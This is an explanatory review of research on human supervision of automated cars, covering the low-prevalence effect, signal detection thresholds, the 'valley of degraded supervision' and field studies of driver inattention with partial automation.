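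People may also respond more slowly when hazards are rare. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people who heard a warning sound as the hazard began took an average of 0.28 seconds to respond when every clip contained a hazard, and 1.67 seconds when only half did. A car at 60 mph travels about 120 feet in the extra time. The two figures come from separate experiments, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. Hazards were also much more common in both experiments than they are on the road.

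### Where an ideal observer would draw the line

Reluctance to report a rare hazard can be reasonable. According to decision theory, the best threshold for reporting depends on how common hazards are and how much harm a miss or a false alarm would do.

Let *p* be the share of events that are hazards. Before the supervisor looks, the odds that the next event is a hazard are *p*/(1 − *p*). What they then see is more typical of hazards than of harmless events by some factor *L*, the likelihood ratio, so the odds after looking are *L* × *p*/(1 − *p*). If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the supervisor should step in whenever a hazard is more likely than not, which means whenever those odds exceed 1. Rearranged, the rule is to step in when

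*L* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

If half of all events are hazards, any evidence that favours a hazard makes one more likely than not. If one event in twenty is a hazard, the evidence has to favour a hazard by more than 19 to 1 to do the same, and if one in a thousand is, by more than 999 to 1.

With the two bell curves of signal detection theory, this threshold corresponds to

*c* = ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / *d′*

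and the hit rate is the part of the hazard curve that lies beyond it. For a supervisor with a *d′* of 3, which is good discrimination, the results are as follows.

| Share of events that are hazards | *L* needed | Best *c* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 19 | 0.98 | 70% | 0.65% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2.30 | 21% | 0.007% |

The supervisor in the bottom row sees as well as the one in the top row but misses nearly four in five hazards. That is the right policy if all errors count the same. A million events at this rate include 1,000 hazards. The supervisor misses 789 of them and raises about 72 false alarms, making 861 errors. With the top row's criterion, the supervisor would miss only 67 hazards but intervene needlessly almost 67,000 times.

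A needless touch of the brake is usually a nuisance, while a missed lorry can kill someone. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to (1 − *p*)/(*kp*). With one hazard per thousand events, the best hit rate rises from 21% to 77% if a miss is 100 times as bad, and back to 93% if it is 1,000 times as bad. High stakes can therefore cancel the effect of rarity completely, at least for an ideal observer. But at the 93% hit rate, the observer would also intervene needlessly in about one harmless event in fifteen. Few owners would put up with this, and some of the interventions would be dangerous, such as braking hard when another vehicle is close behind.

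So the mathematics does not determine how reluctant a real supervisor will be, because that depends on how heavily the person weighs a crash they have probably never had against interruptions they experience every day.

People do not follow the formula for the best criterion exactly. In the session with 4% hazards, where *d′* was 2.53, the best criterion under equal costs would have been about 1.26, but the average participant's was 0.99. Participants were less reluctant to report a hazard than they should have been to minimise errors. They may have given misses extra weight although nothing was at stake, or they may not have adjusted fully to the low hazard rate.

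### Can people correct for it?

Kosovicheva and colleagues ran several versions of their experiment to find out what the effect depends on.

| Feedback | Share of clips with hazards | Missed when rarer | Missed when more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every clip | 4% or 50% | 39.7% | 18.2% |
| After every clip, with a chance to change the answer first | 4% or 50% | 34.1% | 18.0% |
| Only after a missed hazard | 4% or 50% | 25.6% | 16.1% |
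| None after individual clips | 4% or 50% | 26.6% | 23.6% |
| After every clip | 1% or 10% | 56.9% | 36.6% |

The chance to change an answer made little difference, so people were not simply pressing the usual key out of habit. Feedback mattered much more. Without it the effect was no longer significant, presumably because participants could not tell how rare the hazards really were. (In a later analysis of the same data, a small effect remained even then.)

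When supervising drivers hold back and the car brakes by itself, they learn that waiting was right, but when they step in, they often cannot find out whether the car would have handled the situation. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers' own judgments, such as that they did not need to brake, may make them less likely to respond to real hazards. If so, drivers learn to wait when they supervise a car that handles nearly everything.

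Warning people about the effect did not help much. In the experiment with the rarest hazards, half of the participants first read a warning that ended "if you don't find it often, you often don't find it". They did no better than the others, though a benefit would be hard to detect with only 16 people in each group. Attempts to reduce the effect in ordinary visual search have also mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. That searching in pairs did not help is discouraging for companies that put two people in a test car, although the second person there usually has a different job.

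People miss even very dangerous hazards more often when hazards are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined the earlier results with danger ratings of the same clips from 48 other drivers. In the original experiment, rarity raised the miss rate by 32 percentage points for the least dangerous quarter of hazards and by 12 points for the most dangerous quarter. Even in the most dangerous quarter, the miss rate was at least twice as high when hazards were rare.

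The title is a little stronger than the evidence. When participants could correct their answers, the increase for the most dangerous quarter was only 6 points, which was not significant after Song and Wolfe allowed for the number of tests. The 12-point increase in the experiment with 1% and 10% hazards was not significant either, though that experiment had few hazards. The data fit an effect that shrinks as the danger becomes more obvious but may not disappear. If so, rarity would make a supervisor miss a pedestrian half hidden by a van more often, with a smaller effect for a lorry across both lanes.

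### Crashing into something in plain view

The dashboard clips test whether people recognise a hazard. A supervisor must also judge whether the car will deal with it, and people can get this wrong even when they have recognised the hazard. Researchers at Volvo Cars showed this in 2018 in three experiments with 106 company employees, none of whom developed automated driving or worked as test drivers.

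Each participant sat at the wheel of a car that drove itself almost faultlessly around a test track, following another vehicle. After 30 minutes, the lead vehicle swerved, revealing an object about three seconds ahead, either a balloon made to look like a stationary car or a full garbage bag. Drivers could also have seen the object earlier, in a curve 14 seconds before reaching it, but the lead vehicle then hid it again.

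In the first experiment, the car braked by itself. The 30 participants received short instructions to supervise and no reminders. More than a third of them looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other 76 drivers received reminders when they looked away for too long, and 30 of them also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. All 76 got fuller instructions. For 60 of them, this meant half an hour of training on the car's limits, including that it did not detect objects on the road. This time the car did not brake, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object.

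The reminders got drivers to look ahead more, for 93% of the period from 15 to 10 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Five of the 16 people in the second experiment still hit the bag, and all five had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds. In the third experiment, nine of the drivers given hands-on-wheel reminders crashed, and seven of them were holding the wheel. The drivers who crashed differed from the others in how much they trusted the car to handle the situation. They rated their trust at 6.2 out of 7 on average, while the others rated theirs at 3.8. In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One recalled thinking "no it might handle this".

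This is why the researchers blame drivers' expectations more than where they were looking. These drivers had looked at the object, and many were physically ready to steer, but they waited because they expected the car to stop as it always had. By the time the car clearly wasn't going to stop, they had no room left. A camera that monitors the driver's eyes would have rated most of them as attentive.

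In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. Some of the drivers who crashed may have lost time by glancing away, even though they had looked towards the object earlier.

The mistake fits the formula if *p* stands for the share of hazards that the car fails to handle. After half an hour without an error, that share looks close to zero to the supervisor, so even a clear view of an obstacle is weak evidence that they need to act. Seeing the car fail once does not necessarily correct this impression. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the garbage bag appeared. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing about the drift, and five of the 16 later hit the bag.

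But all the participants had highly reliable automation, so the experiments cannot show that fewer would have crashed if the car had failed more often. People were probably also more willing to wait because they were on a closed track with test leaders in the car, and the obstacle was soft. Some said that hitting it would probably not have been dangerous, and two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had chosen not to intervene. The share who would let a car run into a real lorry must be lower, though nobody knows by how much.

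### Ten thousand times rarer

This research is hard to apply mainly because events that count as rare in a laboratory are far more frequent than disengagements on the road. In the slow condition of Greenlee's experiment, drivers met eight dangerous cars every ten minutes at 60 mph, or 0.8 per mile. That is about ten thousand times the lowest disengagement rate that any company reported in California in 2019, which was 76 per million miles (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021).

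The comparison is rough, because a disengagement is not the same as a failure. Bloomfield and colleagues cite simulations by Google/Waymo in which only about one in five manual disengagements would have led to a collision, which would widen the gap, but they also warn that failures nobody noticed may go unreported, which would narrow it. The two rates remain far apart after either correction. The hazard rate in the dashboard clips is not much closer to the rate on the road. Song and Wolfe point out that even at 1% prevalence, participants would see ten hazards an hour, whereas a driver will probably go an hour without any collision or near miss.

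Researchers cannot easily make failures as rare in experiments as they are on the road. At 76 disengagements per million miles, a supervisor travelling at 60 mph would encounter one about every 220 hours, so an experiment with only 30 of them would take 6,600 hours of driving. Researchers therefore either make failures common or stage one failure after a short faultless drive, as researchers did at Volvo. The second method gives people a realistic first failure, but only half an hour, rather than months, to build trust in the system beforehand.

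In the laboratory, misses became more common as hazards became rarer, between 50% and 1% prevalence. Applying this result to such a car assumes that the trend continues far beyond that range. If a supervisor inspects ten events per mile (an invented figure), then 76 failures per million miles is one event in about 130,000. With a *d′* of 3, and if misses and false alarms count as equally bad, a supervisor responding optimally would catch fewer than 1% of the failures. Real supervisors are unlikely to ignore 99% of the obstacles in their path. At some point the fear of a crash must outweigh the effect of rarity, but no experiment shows where. The laboratory results are good evidence that rarity increases misses, but they provide almost none about the size of the effect at real failure rates.

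Extrapolation also assumes that supervisors know how rare failures are. The participants in the clip experiments judged hundreds of scenes and, in most versions, saw after each one whether they had been right. Owners have much less information. After 5,000 miles without a failure, an owner can conclude with 95% confidence only that the car fails less than once every 1,700 miles or so. The owner could not distinguish a car that fails every 10,000 miles from one that fails every million, and would have to rely on the car's reputation, the manufacturer's claims or a general feeling that it drives well. The miss rate might therefore level off once failures become too rare for a supervisor to experience any, because further software improvements would not change what the supervisor sees. It might instead keep rising as faultless miles accumulate, if people treat a long run of success as proof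 that the car can handle anything.

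## Can a more reliable system be more dangerous to supervise?

The supervisor of a more reliable car may miss a larger share of its failures and still have fewer crashes, because there are fewer failures to miss. The car and supervisor together become safer if the failure rate falls by a larger factor than the share of missed failures rises. People worried about this trade-off long before automated cars existed.

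### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, where operators watch an automatic control system and take over when something goes wrong. Designers may automate because they think operators are unreliable, but they still leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including dealing with emergencies. In an emergency the plant is already malfunctioning, so the operator needs more skill than usual, but may have had no chance to practise for months.

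Bainbridge also claimed that operators do not monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. She cited no experiment that tested this, since the Mackworth studies she cited concern time on watch rather than reliability, but the later experiments on rare failures give the claim some support. She doubted that the obvious remedies would help much, because operators who have to keep a log can write down the numbers without noticing what they are, and an alarm for abnormal readings still requires someone to notice when the alarm itself fails.

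The final irony in Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Operators get almost no practice at controlling a plant that rarely needs their help, so the company has to provide that practice some other way.

Operators of a plant often have minutes to work out what is happening. Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold within a few seconds required a reliable automatic response, and that if this was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Many failures of supervised cars are this fast, and carmakers rely on a person to respond to them.

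### The valley of degraded supervision

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, applied similar reasoning to test cars. They wrote that the total rate of observed failures includes the automation's failure rate multiplied by the rate at which the supervisor fails to handle those failures. They added that the supervisor's failure rate depends on the automation's, so supervision gets harder as the automation matures.

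*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) uses a similar product, multiplying the chance of a failure by the chance that it leads to harm and by the severity of the harm. Severity matters for cars too, since a missed failure might scrape a kerb or kill a pedestrian, and the simpler product, which leaves out severity, counts both the same.

It also leaves out harm that supervisors cause by intervening. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a test driver in Mountain View who took control after another car moved abruptly towards the test vehicle. The vehicle, now under manual control, was then in a collision that injured a motorcyclist.

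In a summary of the 2019 paper, Koopman divides the life of a test vehicle into five regions.

| Region | How often the automation fails | What the supervisor is like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every few seconds, dangerously | Should stop the test, since the car does not belong on public roads |
| 2 | Moderately often | Probably alert, because another failure is likely within seconds or minutes; may respond badly or get tired |
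| 3 | Infrequently | May lose focus, and respond late or wrongly |
| 4 | Very infrequently, and the car detects most of its own failures | Fairly inattentive, but good enough because the car is almost safe alone |
| 5 | Essentially never | Present in case "never" turns out to be wrong |

In region 3, the "valley of degraded supervision", failures are too rare to keep the supervisor alert but still common enough to be dangerous. The supervisor probably becomes less reliable from region 1 through region 5, but in regions 4 and 5 the car fails too rarely for this to matter much.

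Koopman's curves are hypothetical. He drew one for a car that is easier to supervise and one for a car that is harder, and only the second falls below the safety of an ordinary human driver. He marked the regions with words like "infrequently", so a company could not use the curves to tell which region its cars are in. Later authors have nevertheless treated the relationship as known. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) cites Koopman's paper and states without qualification that human ability varies non-linearly with the failure rate.

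Koopman advises companies to make supervision stricter as their software improves between regions 2 and 3, and to relax it only when the car by itself is nearly as safe as a human driver. This is sensible even if the valley does not exist, because a rising miss rate cancels some of the benefit of better software.

### How much worse would the supervisor have to get?

Write *f* for the failure rate and *m*(*f*) for the miss rate at that failure rate. Uncorrected failures per mile are then

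*R* = *f* × *m*(*f*)

Suppose an update reduces the failure rate from *f*₁ to *f*₂, and the miss rate goes from *m*₁ to *m*₂. The update has made the car and supervisor more dangerous if *f*₂*m*₂ > *f*₁*m*₁, which rearranges to

*m*₂/*m*₁ > *f*₁/*f*₂

For a more reliable system to be more dangerous to supervise, the share of failures that drivers miss has to rise by a larger factor than failures fall. If failures halve, for example, that share has to more than double.

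In this example with invented figures, a car initially fails once every 1,000 miles and its supervisor misses 1% of the failures.

| Failures | Miss rate | Uncorrected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 1% | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 1% | 1 per 1,000,000 miles |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 5% | 1 per 200,000 miles |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 10% | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 20% | 1 per 50,000 miles |

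In the third row, the supervisor is five times worse than before, but the car is still twice as safe. In the last row, improving the software has doubled the risk.

Supervisors can't miss more than 100% of failures, so *R* is never larger than *f*, which limits how dangerous the system can become. Once the car in the table fails less than once every 100,000 miles, it is safer than it was at the start even if the supervisor misses every failure. A supervisor who already misses 20% of failures can only get five times worse, so making the car more than five times as reliable must make the system safer. The effect can therefore be largest with the best supervisors, because their miss rate can rise by the largest factor.

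The miss rate can also rise without anybody becoming less attentive. Say a car has 100 failures per million miles. Ninety are obvious, and the supervisor misses 1% of those. Ten are subtle, and the supervisor misses 20% of those. Altogether the supervisor misses 2.9 of the 100 failures, or 2.9%. If engineers then fix all the obvious ones, the miss rate rises to 20%, although the supervisor is as good as before and now misses only two failures per million miles. Koopman's insistence that the types of failure matter as well as their frequency is therefore important.

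Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make automation fail more often on purpose to keep operators attentive, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer help because they made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer. The condition above also applies if the extra failures are dangerous. They reduce the total risk only if the miss rate falls by a larger factor than the failure rate rises.

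### Two claims that people run together

One claim is that supervisors get worse as automation gets more reliable. A stronger claim is that the car and supervisor together get worse. The stronger claim implies the first, but the first can easily be true without it.

Bainbridge made only the first claim. Koopman moves between the two in his 2026 restatement, which is about cars the public can buy. He imagines a car that stops at only half of the stop signs. Its supervisor will not trust it, and will either be ready to brake at every sign or switch the feature off. He then imagines a car that stops correctly at 999 signs in a row, and doubts that any supervisor would be ready to brake at the thousandth.

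That argument is persuasive for the first claim but does not establish the second. Per thousand signs, the first car would run 500 without intervention, while the second would run only one even if its supervisor never reacted. For the first car to be safer, its supervisor would have to miss, on average, fewer than one in 500 of the car's errors. A driver who expects to brake at every sign might manage this, but with very little room for error.

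Koopman does make the second claim about traffic lights, saying that a car that stops at most of them is "arguably more dangerous" than one that stops at none. This is plausible because a person whose car never stops by itself is just driving, and experienced drivers seldom run a red light by accident. Suppose they do so once in 10,000 red lights (another invented figure). A car that stops at 99.9% of red lights fails at one in 1,000, so it would be more dangerous if its supervisor missed more than one in ten of those failures.

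He also expects drivers to learn a car's weaknesses one at a time. A driver whose car makes mistakes at exit ramps will watch it closely there, but may stop checking traffic lights after it has handled 50 of them. A single miss rate for the whole car can therefore be misleading, and the condition has to be applied to each kind of failure before adding up the results.

The experiments on rare failures and hazards mostly support the first claim. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a related finding, known as the "lumberjack" analogy: more automation improves routine performance but makes people considerably worse at monitoring for failures and reacting to them. But that finding is about how much of the job is automated, and a car can become more reliable without taking on any new tasks.

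The second claim has much less evidence. When Kosovicheva and colleagues made hazards ten times rarer in their dashboard clips, the miss rate rose from 36.6% to 56.9%, but the number of missed hazards per thousand clips fell from about 37 to about 6. The number had to fall, so this is not evidence against the claim. Even if participants had missed every hazard, the miss rate would have risen only 2.7-fold, too little to offset a tenfold fall in hazards.

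A fair test would need supervisors who start out catching nearly every failure. The Volvo experiments, in which 28% of drivers hit an object after half an hour of faultless automation, suggest how supervisors might perform once the system is reliable. If the same drivers would have missed only 1% of failures in a car that failed every few minutes, any improvement in reliability of less than 28-fold would have raised the total risk. The 1% is a guess, because Volvo did not test such a car.

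### Three million miles to check one number

Suppose a company wants to show that its safety drivers miss fewer than 1% of failures. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the chance of catching *n* failures in a row would be 0.99*ⁿ*. To rule that out with 95% confidence, the company needs a run long enough to bring this chance below 5%:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298

That means about 300 failures without one miss, which takes 3 million miles at one failure per 10,000 miles and 30 million at one per 100,000. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) applies the same logic to crashes and concludes that a company has to test for at least about three times the average distance between crashes. For a critical mishap every 100 million miles, Koopman (2018) recommends testing for three to ten times that distance, or up to roughly a billion miles.

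A supervisor who is good enough may still not pass the test. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, half the rate the company is trying to rule out, the chance of catching all 300 failures is only about 22%. After one miss, the company would need around 470 failures in total to reach the same conclusion.

Nobody can measure an individual owner this way, because 3 million miles would take 250 years at 12,000 miles a year. A large fleet can cover the distance, but only by combining different drivers. Waymo, for example, had driven over 10 million test miles by late 2018. The fleet's software also changes over that distance, which changes the failure rate and may in turn change the miss rate, so the result would be an average over outdated versions of the system. Koopman (2019) points out that some failures are neither random nor independent, so 300 failures may provide much less evidence than 300 independent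 ones would. If 60 come from the same badly painted junction, the safety drivers have probably learned to expect trouble there.

Checking whether the improved car is more dangerous, the outcome that matters most, takes far fewer miles. In the earlier table, a tenfold improvement raises the risk only if the miss rate goes from 1% to more than 10%. Twenty-nine failures in a row without a miss are enough to rule out 10%, which takes 290,000 miles at one failure per 10,000. The company would also have to establish the original 1%, which takes 300,000 miles at one failure per 1,000. A company with a few dozen test cars could therefore check whether an improvement like this one had made its car more dangerous, provided it can tell which interventions prevented a crash and which were unnecessary.

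### The driving instructor

Brad Templeton, who worked on Google's self-driving car project and wrote *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, is more optimistic about human supervision. He compares safety drivers to driving instructors. We let teenagers practise on public roads, although they are a danger to everybody, as long as an adult sits beside them, and often that adult is not a professional. Templeton adds that anything a company learns from one test car improves its whole fleet, whereas a driving lesson improves only one teenager.

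Templeton's comparison with driving instructors supports supervision in region 2 better than in region 3. Learners make frequent mistakes, which give the instructor a reason to stay alert, and the lessons stop once they are reliable enough to pass the test. A closer comparison with the valley would be an instructor who sits beside a competent driver every day for years, waiting for one mistake. Templeton partly accepts this, saying there may be a "valley of danger" in which a car is good enough to make even professionals complacent but not yet good enough to drive unsupervised. He would deal with it by monitoring safety drivers and putting two people in the car.

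He also gives a reason why the valley might be shallower than it looks. Cars tend to have trouble in complicated situations, and safety drivers tend to be more diligent there. If so, they would catch more failures than their average level of attention suggests.

Templeton's figures show how much the demands on a supervisor can vary. When he wrote, Uber's car reportedly needed help every 13 miles, while Google/Waymo had once reported 80,000 miles between interventions. He puts the rate of police-reported accidents for ordinary drivers at about one per 500,000 miles. If every intervention prevented such an accident (most presumably did not), Uber's safety drivers could miss no more than one failure in about 38,000 without doing worse than ordinary drivers, while Google's could miss nearly one in six. Frequent failures require almost perfect supervision. They may also keep people alert, but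 they do not guarantee it. In 2018, Uber's car struck and killed a pedestrian while the employee supervising it was, in Templeton's judgment, completely neglecting her job.

In *I get and review Tesla FSD* (2022), Templeton writes that testing with safety drivers has been safer than ordinary human driving, and he considers the record excellent aside from Uber. This is relevant evidence because it concerns *R*, the risk to the public, rather than how attentive the drivers looked. But he gives no crash counts. He estimates that ordinary drivers have one fatal crash per 80 million miles, eight times the distance Waymo had covered by late 2018, so a record without deaths in those years would have been weak evidence of safety. A fleet could also become more dangerous for a year midway through its development and still be safer than ordinary drivers throughout.

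The evidence since he wrote that is also more mixed. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles of Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, or about one every 57,000 miles. Tesla estimates that the average American driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles. According to TechSpot, each robotaxi carried a trained safety monitor, but in the front passenger seat rather than the driver's seat. TechSpot also notes that Tesla had heavily redacted its crash reports, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these crashes an alert monitor could have prevented. The figures cast doubt on the idea that adding a trained person makes any automation safe. They are little help in judging whether Tesla's cars are in the valley, because that requires comparing them with earlier or later versions of the same software.

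Ordinary owners are a harder case for Templeton, who lists their lack of professional training as one way Tesla differs from other developers. In *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla claims seven times fewer major and minor collisions with the supervised system engaged. Even if that is right, the comparison is with manual driving, and a supervised car could be safer than manual driving but more dangerous than it was a year earlier. Tesla's *FSD (Supervised) Dashboard* breaks down collision rates by quarter, which is closer to the comparison we need. But the company acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving. If owners use a better version on harder streets, collisions per mile could rise even though the supervised car had become safer on every street.

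## How does behaviour change over weeks and months of use?

Owners soon learn how their car behaves, such as which bends it handles badly and how long it allows hands off the wheel. Researchers have lent people partially automated cars and filmed them driving for four to eight weeks to find out whether they watch the road less once they know the car. Most of these studies are small, and their findings differ on how much of the change comes from the automation.

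### Ten drivers and a correction

In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab announced results from 20 Massachusetts volunteers who each drove a borrowed car for a month. Ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, and ten drove a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation. Cameras recorded how often the drivers handled a phone or the car's controls and how often they took both hands off the wheel.

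The original text of IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported that the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention after a month of using Pilot Assist as at the beginning. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The researchers then found errors in their coding of the Volvo video, and recoding all of it raised the figures to more than 3 times and 17 times. They also dropped the Range Rover data, which had no apparent errors but had not gone through the same checks. The corrected paper, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), therefore covers 10 drivers rather than 20. Those 10 were no more inattentive with adaptive cruise control alone than when driving manually.

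The correction presents both new figures as comparisons with the start of the study, but this appears to be a mistake for the figure of 17. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same ten drivers in *Rinse and repeat*. They found that the odds of having both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks were 17.4 times the odds in manual driving and 9.6 times the odds with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks. Driving with both hands off the wheel remained uncommon, rising from 0.5% to 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist.

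Both estimates are also very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 17.4 runs from 3.4 to 88. In the reanalysis, the increase in visual-manual activity (such as using a phone or the car's controls, eating or grooming) is 3.3 times, with an interval from 0.96 to 11.2, which includes no change.

The intervals are wide because the ten drivers hardly used Pilot Assist. The analysis includes 1.6 hours of its use from the first two weeks and 1.0 hour from the last two, across all ten drivers. On average, each driver had about ten minutes of recorded practice before the "experienced" half of the study began. The 6.2% amounts to less than four minutes of driving. The drivers had somewhat more practice than was recorded in the analysis, because the researchers left out slower roads and unclear video. But they probably had much less experience than the phrase "after a month of using Pilot Assist"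 suggests.

### Two more groups of Volvo drivers

The 2024 reanalysis added 19 drivers from the same field trial. Volvo dealers had updated the cars' software twice during the trial without a request from the researchers, who therefore divided the 29 drivers by software version. The first update kept the automated steering engaged through more curves and past more exits. The second made the reminders to hold the wheel more insistent.

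The table shows the share of time drivers spent on visual-manual activities. For Pilot Assist, it also gives the total hours of driving each figure is based on.

| Drivers | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten, before the updates | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% of 1.6 hours | 18.8% of 1.0 hour |
| Ten, after the steering update | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% of 2.4 hours | 24.7% of 0.6 hours |
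| Nine, after both updates | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% of 18.0 hours | 33.7% of 7.9 hours |

The drivers in the top two rows were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it at first, and less careful later. The nine drivers in the bottom row spent about a third of their time with Pilot Assist on other activities from the start, and that share barely changed.

One explanation is that experience depends on hours of use rather than weeks. The nine averaged two hours each with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight, compared with 10 to 15 minutes for the others, so they may have got over their initial caution within days, which two-week averages could not show. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), similarly suggests that spending a lot of time on roads where the system works well may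 have led to the early distraction. But the researchers had also changed the recruitment criteria, and the training for this group emphasised the benefits of the automation, whereas the earlier training emphasised its limits.

The table also shows that some of the increase was unrelated to automation. Among the original ten drivers, the odds of visual-manual activity rose 3.3-fold with Pilot Assist but also 1.4-fold in manual driving, perhaps because people were getting used to the borrowed car and the cameras. Dividing the first figure by the second leaves a 2.4-fold increase that might be due to the automation. For the nine drivers in the bottom row, the same calculation gives 0.6, because their odds of visual-manual activity rose in manual driving but stayed about the same with automation.

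A group average can also rise without anybody changing, if cautious drivers stop using the system and the remaining recordings come mostly from bolder ones. Some people tried Pilot Assist cautiously and decided against it, and Reagan and colleagues think this probably exaggerated the increase they found in 2021. This is a particular worry for the second group, whose result for the last two weeks comes from 36 minutes of driving, so one person eating for three of those minutes would add 8 percentage points.

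Another month-long study by IIHS and the AgeLab recorded much more use of automation. In it, 14 people who had never used partial automation before drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the car's initial reminders to apply force to the steering wheel became 26% more frequent per 1,000 miles between the first week and the fourth, while escalated warnings became 64% less frequent as drivers learned to respond in time. Drivers also looked away, did other things and had both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around a reminder. This is better evidence of a change with practice than the Volvo results for the first two groups, although 14 drivers is a small sample and the researchers measured inattention only around the reminders.

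### One day a week without automation

Comparing drivers' behaviour with and without automation can be misleading because they choose when to switch it on. Someone who uses it on an empty interstate and drives by hand in heavy traffic will probably text more with the automation on, even if it has no effect on their willingness to text.

A team at the University of Utah lent cars with partial automation to 30 commuters who had never used it before, for six to eight weeks. Fourteen got a Tesla, nine a Volvo, six a Nissan and one a Cadillac. On one randomly chosen day each week, participants had to drive without the automation. The researchers compared video from that day with video from another day that week with similar weather. While coding the drivers' behaviour, they taped over the part of the monitor that showed whether the automation was on, so that it could not influence their coding.

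With the automation on, participants looked more tired and texted more than when they chose to drive by hand. Neither difference appeared in comparison with days when they had to drive by hand. Listening to the radio was the only activity more common with automation in both comparisons, and it is not much of a safety concern.

Participants used the automation more than 70% of the time on interstates, and this did not change over the weeks. They used it less when traffic, weather or roadworks made driving harder. As the weeks passed, they did more things unrelated to driving and handled their phones more, but the researchers found no sign that this increase was greater with the automation on. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, a report on the whole project for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) conclude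 that the increase may not be a direct result of relying too much on the automation.

That seems fair, though finding no difference among 30 people is weak evidence that there isn't one. Only 12 of them still provided video in week eight, when any effect of long experience should have been largest. Texting was unusually rare in the first week and fairly steady afterwards, so part of the upward trend may come from people forgetting about the cameras.

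Warnings from the cars became more frequent over the weeks, and Strayer's team interpret this as a sign of more relaxed monitoring. But the warnings may not be a very good indicator of monitoring. In every model except the Cadillac, the warning came on when the driver applied too little force to the steering wheel, regardless of where they were looking. In the IIHS study of Autopilot, about half of the reminders came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. People who get more of these warnings may be watching the road less, or they may have learned that the warnings are harmless and easy to silence.

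In the practice experiment by McDonnell and colleagues, the same 30 people also drove two stretches of interstate with a researcher on board, before and after the loan. They responded to an artificial signal while the researchers recorded their brain waves. Strayer and colleagues report that, judging by their responses, drivers paid more attention to driving under partial automation than when driving by hand. After six to eight weeks of practice, this attention had fallen significantly on the simpler of the two highways, though the brain waves showed no such fall.

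But a driver may have more attention to spare for the signal either because they have stopped checking what the car is doing or because practice has made checking easier. The participants' reports fit both explanations. They said they had become more comfortable letting their minds wander, but also that they knew the risks and kept monitoring in case they had to take over.

### Why a much larger study found no difference

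The largest of these studies, *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, by Rau, Russell and colleagues, found no increase in distraction with automation. In it, 120 drivers around Washington, DC, each borrowed one of five vehicle models for four weeks. They drove 216,585 miles, including 70,384 with both steering and speed automated. The researchers compared 15-second clips of driving with both functions on, one on, or neither on. In all three cases, drivers did things unrelated to driving about equally often and took their eyes off the road for about the same length of time.

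Drivers were less likely to use the automation in heavy traffic, in rain or away from interstates. That pattern of use should have made them look more distracted with the automation on, but it didn't, so this result is harder to dismiss than it might seem.

However, the comparison combined all four weeks, so it could have missed a change between them. Among the original ten Volvo drivers, the share of Pilot Assist driving time spent on visual-manual activities more than tripled over the month. Yet it averaged about 11%, compared with about 14% in manual driving, so the averages alone would suggest that Pilot Assist made the drivers slightly more attentive. Rau's team sampled every week, so comparing the same clips week by week could show whether their drivers changed in the same way.

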